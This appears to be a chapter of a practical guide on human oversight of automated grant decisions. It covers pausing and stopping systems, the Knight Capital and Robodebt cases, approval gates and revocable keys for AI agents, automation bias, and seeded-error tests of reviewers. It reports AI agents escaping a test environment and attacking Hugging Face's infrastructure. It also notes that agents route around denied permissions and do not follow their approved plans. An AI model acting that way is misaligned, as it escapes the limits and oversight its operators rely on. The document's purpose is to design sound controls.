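Shutting down a whole system is too blunt a response to a local problem. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) argues for temporary interventions, after which the system takes over again. For example, a driver can pause automatic parking while small children walk past, then let the car finish.

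Herrmann's scheme applies to decisions about cases as well as to moving machines. A grants reviewer could reject a recommendation and have the system assess the application again once a missing document arrives. The reviewer could also correct one figure or threshold for the current case and let the system recalculate. A manager could set a rule for a whole type of case, such as not counting missing documents against applicants from a flooded district for 14 days. The manager could first test that rule on last month's applications to see how many extra payments it would cause.

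The temporary rule ends by itself, so nobody has to remember to switch it off. People may also intervene sooner if that doesn't shut down the service.

However, automatic resumption is dangerous when people intervened because they suspected a fault. If the pause expires before anyone has repaired the fault, the errors start again. The flood rule can expire on a date, but a pause for a suspected fault should end only when someone has shown that the fault is gone. Operation should then resume in steps, with reviewers checking the first few hundred decisions. Official rules give little guidance on this. Perez examined 40 AI governance instruments and found that seven contain binding requirements on stopping, and none gives a complete account of when operation may resume.

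Herrmann adds that people should not have to intervene over and over. If reviewers make the same correction every week, the agency should repair the system.

### A time budget for stopping

A fault goes on doing harm until someone has noticed it, decided to act and carried out the stop:

wrong decisions = decisions per day × share affected × (days to detect + days to decide + days to stop)

The agency receives an average of about 333 applications per calendar day, so a fault that affects 5% of decisions produces about 17 wrong ones a day. Suppose detecting the fault takes four days, deciding to stop the system takes one and a half, and stopping it takes half a day. The fault would then produce about 100 wrong decisions. Letting the duty manager decide within an hour, instead of waiting for a committee, would cut that to about 76 without better monitoring.

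The formula can also show how quickly a fault must be stopped. If the agency will accept at most 40 wrong decisions from a single fault, it has 2.4 days to stop one that affects 5% of cases. A fault that affects every case reaches that limit in under three hours if the system runs round the clock, so it needs an automatic stop, while people can manage the slower fault.

The duty manager should act well before there is proof of a fault. On a working day the system handles 500 applications, so the 5% fault causes 25 errors, which cost 25,000 euros if they are wrong payments. Running on the fallback rule sends about 200 files a day to reviewers instead of 100, which costs an extra 2,000 euros. Stopping the system is therefore cheaper if the chance of a real fault is above 8%. If another 100 households also wait each day, and the agency values each wait at 50 euros, the threshold rises to 28%.

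### Knight Capital had no working stop

On 1 August 2012 a software fault at the US stockbroker Knight Capital ran for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than 460 million dollars. The software, which contained no AI, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the incident in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

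A technician had copied new code to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 the firm had moved the counter that stopped this function when an order was complete, without retesting the function. The new orders carried a marker that switched the old function on. Without a working counter, it kept sending orders, turning 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

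Between about 8:01 that morning and the market open at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails identifying the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Once trading began, the technology team searched for the cause while the system stayed connected to the market. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. That activated the old function on those servers too, so the bad orders multiplied.

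The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of 2 million dollars, but no software enforced it. Knight built up positions of about 6.65 billion dollars at an average of more than 2 million a second, so an enforced limit would have tripped almost at once. The firm had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but the SEC found no procedure for halting this system and no clear guidance on when to disconnect it. Knight agreed to pay a 12 million dollar penalty (SEC, 2013).

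The design fault was that people had to understand the problem before they could stop the system. A grants officer should be able to stop payments before finding out why they are wrong. The attempted repair, going back to the previous version, also failed, though many engineers would consider it the safe move. Drills should therefore test the version the agency would go back to, as well as the switch.

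### Robodebt had appeals that changed nothing

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated process known as Robodebt to claim back social security payments. It took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the period it covered, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.

The method fails for anyone with irregular work. Suppose someone earns 13,000 Australian dollars in the first half of the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the second half. The income averages 500 dollars a fortnight over the year's 26 fortnights, so the person appears to have hidden 6,500 dollars despite correctly reporting no income during the 13 fortnights on benefits. Anyone who did not supply enough information to explain such a gap received a debt.

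The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least 1.763 billion dollars from about 433,000 people and recovered about 751 million, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). It kept making these claims despite numerous Administrative Appeals Tribunal rulings that rejected income averaging as a basis for a debt.

People could appeal, and some won, but one weakness was that very few tried. Professor Terry Carney told the University of Sydney (2023) that 0.05% of the unlawful debts reached the tribunal. In an earlier judgment, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia described many of those affected as "ill-equipped to properly understand or to challenge" the claims.

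The other weakness was that a successful appeal settled only one person's debt. According to the Royal Commission's report, quoted in The Canberra Times, the department "felt free to reject the reasoning" in the rulings. An appeal by the department would have made the cases public, but it did not lodge one. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) recounts the Royal Commission's finding that the departments had no system for reviewing the tribunal's decisions and learning from them.

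Refunds came late but reached most people. By the time of the 2021 settlement, the government had refunded $707.9 million of the $751 million. In June 2026, the court replaced that settlement with one that provides a further $475 million in compensation.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear path to review for anyone affected by an automated decision. It also recommended that staff not recover a debt while the person disputes it, unless the law expressly allows recovery, and that they bring significant rulings to senior officials. The practice of disregarding rulings may have continued after the scheme ended. The Commonwealth Ombudsman notes that in October 2024 the Department of Social Services announced that it would review another set of debts using its own reading of the law rather than a tribunal decision from that August. A department may have good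 grounds to disagree with a tribunal, but it should settle the disagreement by appealing.

For the grants agency, the most useful change is to connect appeals to the override and stop paths. The agency gives each successful appeal a code for its cause, and a second successful appeal with the same cause triggers a pause. The agency must follow a tribunal's ruling or challenge it within a fixed time. It also searches for other households affected by the same error and pays them without waiting for them to complain. The median tribunal case about Australian social security and child support took 16 weeks in 2023–24, which is far too long for an emergency grant, so the table gives the agency ten working days for its own answer.

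A lack of appeals is very weak evidence that decisions are correct. If reviewers confirmed every flag from the original screen, the agency would wrongly refuse 460 households a month. At Robodebt's appeal rate, only one of these households would reach a tribunal about every four months.

People also can't appeal against a machine's decision if they don't know a machine made it. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes tuberculosis screening in Tanzania in which software reads the X-ray without a radiologist. Patients do not learn that software made the assessment and have no formal way to ask for a human check, although someone whose case is missed could go home with an untreated, infectious disease. The study used published documents and no patient interviews, so individual clinics may do better. The agency should state in its refusal letter that it used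 software, which facts affected the decision and how to reach a person.

### Approval gates and revocable access for agents

An agent that investigates a suspected fraud ring could open 200 files, write to banks and freeze applications before anyone reviews its work. An approval gate makes it wait for a person's approval before taking certain actions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes three tiers. The agent takes safe, reversible actions, such as searches, without asking. If people can repair an action's effects, the agent goes ahead, notifies the user and offers an undo. It waits for approval before doing anything irreversible or high-stakes, such as sending money. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) adds a check before these tiers, in which the software always blocks any action on a forbidden list.

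The guide puts sending an email in the middle tier, but nobody can undo a refusal letter once a household has read it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests judging how reversible each action is, because actions of the same type can carry very different risks.

Approval gates stop working when there are too many of them. Most of the 15 products in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ask for approval at every command or call. A supervisor with an hour a day to review an agent's requests can spend six minutes on each if there are ten, but only 12 seconds on each if there are 300. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe the result of too many requests as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

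One remedy is for the user to approve a plan instead of each step. But Mitchell and colleagues also report that experienced developers tend to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and the agent may not follow it. The software therefore has to hold the agent to the plan. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) suggests a staged version, in which the user first authorises limited exploration. The agent then uses what it learns to look for a plan that works within its existing access, and must request any wider access separately. Once the user has approved a decision, the calls that carry it out need no further approval.

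The *Hitchhiker's Guide* also suggests that developers consider automatically allowing any type of action that users always approve. This is risky because a long run of approvals may only show that the supervisor has stopped checking. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described giving up on checking because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. The agency should look at how the approved actions turned out before it removes an approval step, and it should never count silence as approval.

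Denying an agent permission may not prevent the outcome, because agents typically look for another route to it. An agent that is not allowed to freeze an application could ask the bank to hold the payment. The denial should therefore cover the outcome, and the program that grants permissions should enforce the denial.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for stop mechanisms outside the agent's own reasoning, ranging from slowing the agent down to shutting it off. Revocable credentials are one way to build this. A separate server issues the agent digital keys that each expire after a few minutes, and an officer stops the agent by telling the server to issue no more. If the payment service checks only the expiry time, an agent that makes one payment a minute could make up to 60 payments after the officer's order if its key lasts an hour, but only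 five if the key lasts five minutes.

Actions already in the queue may still go through after someone stops the system, so the stop has to cancel them too. If the system makes payments, each one also needs a unique number that the bank will accept only once. Otherwise, staff who restart a half-finished batch could pay some households twice.

Carrying out an action in stages leaves time to cancel it. If the agency holds each payment for 24 hours, it can cancel all the wrong payments caused by a fault that it finds and stops within a day. The hold would only cut the wrong payments from the six-day fault from 100 to about 83, and every household would wait a day longer for emergency money. Holding only unusual payments, such as the first to a new bank account, may be a better compromise.

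Someone other than an agent's owner may also have to stop it. According to Perez, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026, and about 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face halted the attack before it knew who was behind it, and OpenAI took another four days to establish that its agents were responsible. The grants agency's bank should therefore be able to block the agency's payments on its own authority, and have a telephone number to call when it does.

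### What discourages people from overriding

A reviewer with full authority to override the system may still have reasons not to. Suppose a reviewer is expected to handle 15 files a day at 30 minutes each, and every override requires an extra 20-minute form. Three justified overrides then take an extra hour, which leaves the reviewer two files short of the target. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who have to file a report after an override may let a bad recommendation stand if they doubt they can explain their decision. Reviewers should record the same thing whether they agree with the system or override it, namely one sentence and a link to the document that decided the case.

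Fear of blame has a similar effect. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for EU institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that people may not override a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. Audits can make this worse. If the agency checks every override but only 1% of agreements, and reviewers are wrong in 10% of each, it will find 100 errors per 1,000 overrides but only one per 1,000 agreements. Reviewers will soon notice that agreeing is safer for them. The agency should audit the same share of overrides and agreements, and judge each decision on what the reviewer could have known at the time.

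In medicine, there is also a fear that overriding an AI could lead to legal liability. Axios ran the headline "Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy" in November 2026, and earlier experiments give the worry some support. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) found that mock jurors judged doctors more favourably if they accepted an AI's advice to give standard care than if they rejected it. Rejecting an AI's advice to give unusual care did not protect doctors in the same way. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2025) found that mock jurors sided with the patient more often when an AI had spotted the abnormality that the radiologist missed.

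These cases were short and invented, and real trials have expert witnesses and judges, so the results may not hold in court. But the fear of a lawsuit can be enough to make a doctor cautious. An employer can reduce the pressure to follow the system by promising in writing to defend staff who record a reason for overriding it, and by tracking how often it is wrong.

### When overriding discards good advice

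Making overrides easy also makes it easier for people to reject advice that is right. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014), clinicians had overridden about half of roughly 157,000 alerts, and the researchers judged only 53% of a sample of those overrides appropriate. In the Kenyan clinics, officers ignored nearly a quarter of red alerts, although experts judged most of the advice sound.

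Sending fewer useless alerts is likely to work better than requiring extra forms for overrides, because people who dismiss bad alerts all day get used to dismissing alerts. Extra forms would be the wrong response because they would also obstruct correct overrides, and more than half of the overrides in Nanji and colleagues' sample were correct.

Wrongly refusing someone costs the agency 2,000 euros and wrongly paying someone costs 1,000, which is another reason to treat overrides that pay people differently from overrides that refuse them. Overriding the system to pay someone is worthwhile if more than a third of such overrides are right, but overriding it to refuse someone requires more than two thirds to be right. One reviewer should therefore be able to approve a payment alone, while a second should check any refusal that goes against the system's advice. At 20 euros a check, the second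 review pays for itself if it prevents one wrong refusal in every 100 checks.

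## Testing whether reviewers catch the system's errors

A second check on refusals is worthwhile only if the reviewer notices the system's mistakes. Giving reviewers authority, time and a readable screen makes this possible, but the agency has to measure how often they catch mistakes.

### Two standards

The agency can require reviewers working with the system to do better than the system alone, or to do no worse than reviewers alone. Suppose that on 100 referred files the system alone gets 90 right, reviewers without it get 80, and reviewers who see its recommendations get 85. The reviewers who see the recommendations meet the second standard but not the first, since the agency would get more decisions right by using the system alone.

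Improving on the system's accuracy matters most for decisions that the agency could leave to software, such as routine approvals, because a reviewer who lowers accuracy there only does harm. A person has to decide refusals anyway, so the agency needs to know at least that the recommendations aren't making that person's decisions worse. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three increasingly demanding forms of effective oversight: taking over when a system fails, detecting its errors, and "synergy", where person and system together outperform either alone. Synergy meets both the standard for approvals and the standard for refusals.

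### A heart-sound classifier that failed

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested what people do as a system gets worse. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 junior doctors and 11 experienced physicians. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from what they believed was an AI system. They had read that its accuracy in validation was 96%, but the researchers had edited the recommendations so that 90% were right in the first block of ten sounds, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the last. In the last block, the picture of the sound on the screen also came from a different recording, as another clue to the malfunction.

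Participants' average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, they were less accurate than the system, which scored 90%. In the other three blocks, after the system began to fail, they were more accurate than the system but less accurate than people who had not yet seen its advice.

Half the participants classified each sound before they saw the recommendation and could then change their answer. The researchers expected this technique, which psychologists call cognitive forcing, to help, but it brought no overall improvement. In the last block, this group got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. The group's initial answers stayed about as accurate throughout, but people's confidence in them fell sooner than their trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led participants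 to doubt themselves before they doubted the software.

Only 12.5% of participants mentioned the declining reliability without prompting, and 37.5% did so when asked directly about changes. Yet many were acting on it. Participants were 58% accurate in the last block, where every recommendation was wrong, so they rejected 58% of the recommendations. Their accuracy in the first block implies that they rejected at most 29% there. A manager who counted rejections would have seen a failure that most participants did not report.

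The experiment has limits. The participants saw no patient and had little clinical information beyond the recording. The blocks always came in the same order, and the last one combined useless advice with mismatched pictures, so nobody can tell which caused the result there. Real faults are usually subtler than a fall to zero within 40 cases. The unaided baseline comes from only 24 people. In a clinic, fatigue and time pressure would probably make errors harder to catch.

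### How much of the damage comes from trusting a machine

In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half of them received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, this group scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning and the other group scored 85%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without deliberate errors, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points.

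This result may show the effect of wrong information in general rather than automation bias, since a doctor who reads a false statement in a textbook may also reason worse. The trial compared wrong advice with right advice from the same chatbot. To isolate automation bias, it would have had to give people the same false statement from a machine and from another source.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) made almost exactly that comparison with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI system. A list showed which of the five answers were right, so teachers could easily work out the fair mark. It was 8 for some teachers, making the proposal too harsh, and 2 for others, making it too lenient.

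When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers' own marks were an average of 1.4 points from the fair mark if the proposal was attributed to a colleague and 1.6 if it was attributed to an AI. After adjustment for other differences, the AI label increased this error by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the proposal was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. Teachers therefore deferred more to the AI on harsh marks, but this effect was small compared with the error that remained whoever had proposed the mark. This suggests that much of the harm comes from the wrong advice itself rather than from trust in a machine. The experiment used one easy exercise with no consequences for a student, so it is weak evidence of how teachers mark under pressure.

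The direction of the error matters for the grants agency because a harsh mark resembles a wrong refusal, which is the agency's more serious mistake. A single catch rate for wrong refusals and wrong payments could hide that reviewers are worse at catching the wrong refusals, which cost households money.

Experience reduces the damage from wrong advice but doesn't remove it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy dropped from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers.

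*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in ordinary care that found less sign of a problem. Doctors who had a chatbot's help wrote clinical notes almost indistinguishable from those of doctors without it. This is evidence that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot's output wholesale, but it doesn't show whether they would have caught a mistake.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group saw the chatbot's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light, both based on the average of three other language models' ratings. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

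The nudge combined an accuracy figure with a traffic light, and the trial cannot separate their effects. The accuracy figure may have done little, since a similar figure did not protect Schlicker's participants and may have misled them. The traffic light is in effect a second opinion from three models, so some of the gain may have come from better information rather than closer attention. The light would probably help less with errors that language models share, because all three models could rate a wrong answer highly.

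### When people improve on a system

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations. When people were better, the combination outperformed both by 0.46. One team tested an AI that was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On the birds, similar participants were 81% accurate alone and 90%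 accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023. Models have improved since then, so a reviewer will now lower accuracy on more tasks. However, the averages leave out rare, serious failures of normally reliable systems, and many offices have a reviewer mainly to catch those failures.

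Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) partly challenged this discouraging average in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They re-examined the 74 papers behind it and found that only ten had told participants whether their answers were right. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. When people received both explanations and feedback, human–AI combinations tended to outperform the better of the two alone by 0.30 standard deviations, although the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no gain. With explanations but no feedback, combinations fell short by 0.31. These results compare different studies, none of which varied feedback experimentally. It is still plausible that feedback helps, because a reviewer who never learns the outcome cannot find out when the system deserves trust.

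Clinical studies have found similar results. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that Liu and colleagues pooled 52 studies of human-AI teams in health care. They found that AI generally helped clinicians, but that teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other.

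People can also trust a system too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, although extra information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct this, most cases should go to either a person or the AI alone, and few to a person with the AI's help. A test of reviewers therefore has to count the good recommendations they reject as well as the bad ones they accept.

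### Running a seeded-error test

A seeded error is a recommendation that the agency knows is wrong and places among real ones. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes using seeded flaws to test human review at AI companies. It cites a precedent in medicine, where samples with known but undisclosed results go through testing alongside those of real patients.

A cheaper check can come first. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. If the system's recommendations are wrong on 10% of referred files and reviewers override 2%, they cannot be catching more than a fifth of the errors. A higher override rate proves little, since the overrides may be on the wrong files, and the agency then needs the full test:

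1. Collect mistakes that the system has really made, such as a misread payslip, an omitted letter or last year's income limit. Make half of the seeded errors wrong refusals and half wrong approvals.
2. Build the test files from closed, fully investigated applications, with new names and dates. The software must intercept the decision so that no money or letter goes out. If reviewers normally telephone applicants, a colleague has to answer for the invented household.
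3. Include files with correct recommendations, to measure how often reviewers wrongly reverse them.
4. Run the test during ordinary work, including the busiest week of the month and the last hour of a shift.
5. Set the minimum catch rate before anyone sees the results.

The frequency of seeded errors affects the result. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) describes a "prevalence effect", in which people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. A test with errors in half the files would therefore overstate how many errors reviewers normally catch. If 180 of the month's 1,800 referred files already have a wrong recommendation, adding 54 files with seeded errors raises the share from 10% to just under 13%, which is close enough to normal. At that rate, seeding 100 errors takes almost two months.

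If reviewers catch 70 of the 100 errors, the 95% interval for their true catch rate runs from about 60% to 78%. With 400 seeded errors and the same catch rate, it would narrow to between 65% and 74%. Results for individuals are much less certain. If six reviewers split the 100 errors, each sees about 17, and someone who catches 12 could have a true rate anywhere from 47% to 87%. The agency should therefore use the test to judge the review arrangement, not individual reviewers, and tell staff so. It should also tell them that the files contain seeded errors, but not where they are.

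The agency can set the minimum catch rate according to how much harm it will accept. The original screen wrongly flags 460 eligible households a month, so reviewers who catch 70% of these errors still refuse 138 eligible households. If the agency will accept no more than 50 wrongful refusals a month, reviewers have to catch at least 89% of the errors. To be confident that the true rate is that high, the agency would need to see reviewers catch about 96 of 100 errors in a test.

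Some errors never reach a reviewer. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, notes that oversight depends partly on which outputs people get to see. The agency should therefore also submit some false applications at the start of the process. If the system automatically approves half of the applications with a certain kind of forged payslip, and reviewers catch 70% of the rest, the office as a whole stops only 35% of them.

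### What imperfect reviewers do to the referral rule

The earlier referral thresholds, which came from Chow's rule, assumed that reviewers are always right. Let c be the share of wrong approvals that they catch, and f the share of correct approvals that they wrongly reverse. Approving an application without review has an expected cost of 1,000p. With a review, the expected cost is

20 + 1,000 × p × (1 − c) + 2,000 × (1 − p) × f

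The review is therefore worth its cost only when

p > (20 + 2,000f) / (1,000c + 2,000f)

| Wrong approvals caught | Correct approvals wrongly reversed | Review pays when p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.020 |
| 70% | 0% | 0.029 |
| 70% | 2% | 0.081 |
| 90% | 2% | 0.064 |
| 70% | 0.5% | 0.042 |

Wrong reversals affect the threshold much more than missed errors do. Most applicants with a low p are eligible, so a reviewer has many more chances to wrongly refuse an eligible applicant than to catch an ineligible one. Cutting wrong reversals from 2% to 0.5% lowers the threshold more than raising the catch rate from 70% to 90% does.

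Suppose 700 of the 1,800 referred applications have p between 0.02 and 0.081, and that 28 of these are ineligible. Reviewing all 700 costs 14,000 euros and prevents about 20 wrong payments, worth 20,000 euros. It also causes about 13 wrong refusals, which cost 27,000 euros. The agency would save about 21,000 euros a month by approving them all without a review.

But automatic approvals would then include 60 ineligible applicants instead of 32, which uses up most of the agency's limit of 80 wrong payments. The agency should first try to reduce wrong reversals. The second check on refusals that go against the system's advice does this and takes few resources. If it stops three quarters of the wrong reversals, the threshold drops to about 0.042.

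Estimating f also requires a lot of data. If reviewers wrongly reverse 8 of 400 correct approvals, the true rate could be from 1% to 4%, which puts the threshold between 0.06 and 0.13. The agency shouldn't change its thresholds based on one small test.

Imperfect review of refusals is still very valuable. If reviewers catch 70% of the original screen's 460 wrong flags and wrongly reverse 2% of its 720 correct ones, the monthly cost is 394,000 euros, well under half the cost when reviewers confirm every flag.

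Improving reviewers can help as much as improving the model. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a process for the main US food-benefit programme in which AI flags payment errors and reviewers correct them. When reviewers correct all flagged errors instead of 60%, the number of jurisdictions that reach the target through AI-guided review alone rises from 17 to 21. Raising the share of detectable errors that the AI flags from 60% to 100% has the same effect.

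### Ways to catch more errors

The agency's screen for referred cases already asks reviewers to make their own judgment before seeing the system's advice. Evidence that this helps is mixed. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites experiments in which it improved decisions, but it did not help Schlicker's participants. Their problem arose after the first judgment, when they could abandon a right answer on seeing wrong advice.

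The agency could close that gap by locking the first reviewer's answer and sending disagreements with the system to a second reviewer who sees neither answer. Suppose reviewers are right 80% of the time and the system 90%, with independent errors. They would disagree on 26% of files, requiring 468 extra reviews a month and costing 9,360 euros. If the second reviewer is also right 80% of the time, about 93% of final decisions would be correct. Shared errors would reduce the gain, because nobody checks a file again when the first reviewer and the system agree.

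General training on AI is not enough, as the physicians who had 20 hours of training showed. Green also cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify. Practice on known errors, with the answer given immediately afterwards, is more promising because it supplies the feedback that Berger and colleagues found missing. The agency often learns the true outcome of a grant late or never, so seeded files may be a reviewer's only source of quick feedback. Practice files must differ from test files so that reviewers can't pass the test by remembering the answers.

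Training should also teach reviewers what to check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed those defects. A grants reviewer who confirms that every box contains a number is doing much the same, and would learn more by comparing the date on the payslip with the income period.

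Reviewers can also lose the skill they need, which researchers call deskilling. *The oversight paradox* (World Economic Forum, 2026) argues that as a system does more of the thinking, its reviewer has less first-hand command of the work and becomes less able to spot mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. The software company Evolution AI cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report as reporting that doctors' detection rates dropped by about 6 percentage points after several months of working with AI. Schlicker and colleagues cite an observational study of this risk by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), but observational studies cannot rule out other causes.

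*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends scheduled practice without the machine. The agency could have each reviewer decide files without recommendations for one day every two weeks. This would also show how well reviewers decide alone, which the agency has to know before it can apply the second standard. Rotating staff between reviewing, telephone work and appeals might relieve the monotony, but none of the experiments above tested this.

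A second reviewer helps most with proposed refusals. If two reviewers each catch 70% of wrong refusals independently, and either can reverse one, together they catch 91%. Wrong refusals from the original screen fall from 138 to 41 a month, within the limit of 50, and the monthly cost, including the extra reviews, falls from 394,000 euros to about 239,000. The same rule would be harmful for approvals, because two reviewers who can each reverse a correct approval make almost twice as many wrong reversals, and the threshold at which review is worth its cost rises to 0.12.

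The second reader could be another AI system. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI systems on ten psychology papers with 100 planted errors. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information. An AI second reader might therefore miss the letter that a summary left out. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the results don't show how many correct decisions such a reader would challenge.

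An AI reader's instructions also affect how much it checks. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude model checked drafts that had a 30% chance of containing a wrong figure. When it was told the chance was 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per draft. The agency should not tell an AI second reader that the first system is nearly always right.

Combining independent answers may be better than asking one person to correct another's. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* reports that ensembles combining physicians' and language models' diagnoses outperformed either group alone. Even with combined answers, a refused household would still need one named person to be accountable for the decision.

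Sending reviewers fewer but harder cases gives them more time for each. If the agency stops reviewing the 700 low-risk applications, six reviewers together see 55 files a day instead of 90, and the average time per file rises from 30 minutes to 49. Ineligible applicants also make up 49% of those files instead of 32%, and reviewers should miss fewer of them when they are less rare. But reviewing only difficult files all day is tiring, so the agency should repeat the seeded test after the change.

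People also can't always correct the system on harder cases. *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* reports that showing people an AI's two best answers when its confidence was low raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%. The gain came mainly from people adopting correct suggestions rather than overriding wrong ones. Overall accuracy can therefore improve even when reviewers catch few of the system's errors.

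### When review makes a bad system look safe

Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms, and argues that most research suggests people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. Green argues that promising human review therefore makes a faulty system look safe to adopt, and shifts blame from the managers and suppliers who chose it to the staff who operate it.

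One of Green's examples is the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a false face-recognition match. The police chief blamed the detectives' "horrible investigation", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Kasneci and Kasneci call such arrangements "fictional human oversight", where a reviewer is present but lacks the practical capacity to judge independently. They want organisations to test explicitly whether reviewers have this capacity, instead of claiming to have a human in the loop.

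Green's first point is too strong if it means that review achieves nothing. Schlicker's participants rejected more than half of the wrong advice in the last block, and in Vaccaro's analysis people working with AI did better on average than people alone. Green also mentions an evaluation in Pennsylvania in which staff overrode many of a child-welfare tool's errors, and accepts that it is an open question how much oversight could improve with better design. In the grants office, reviewers who catch 70% of wrong refusals save the agency hundreds of thousands of euros a month.

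The second point is stronger, and it holds even when reviewers catch some of the errors. The same reviewers still refuse 138 eligible households a month, and the agency can truthfully write in each refusal letter that a person checked the case. An agency that knows its catch rate and keeps the system unchanged has accepted those refusals, so its managers should be held responsible for them.

Green would require an agency to show evidence that people can oversee an algorithm before the agency adopts it. The evidence would come first from laboratory experiments and then from tests with the staff who will use the algorithm. The agency would publish its justification, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. For the grants system, the justification should include the catch rate for wrong refusals, the rate of wrong reversals and the expected number of eligible households refused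 each month. If reviewers still fall short of the minimum after the remedies have been tried, the system should stop recommending refusals for that kind of case.

Even if reviewers caught every error, the agency would still have to decide whether it should use the system at all. Green argues that effective reviewers could make an unjust system harder to oppose, because its defenders could point to how well the checks work.

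## Evaluating the system before release

To decide whether to use the system, the agency needs evidence, most of it before the first household gets a decision. It can collect this evidence in four steps, each closer to real use than the one before. Mistakes in the later steps have more serious consequences.

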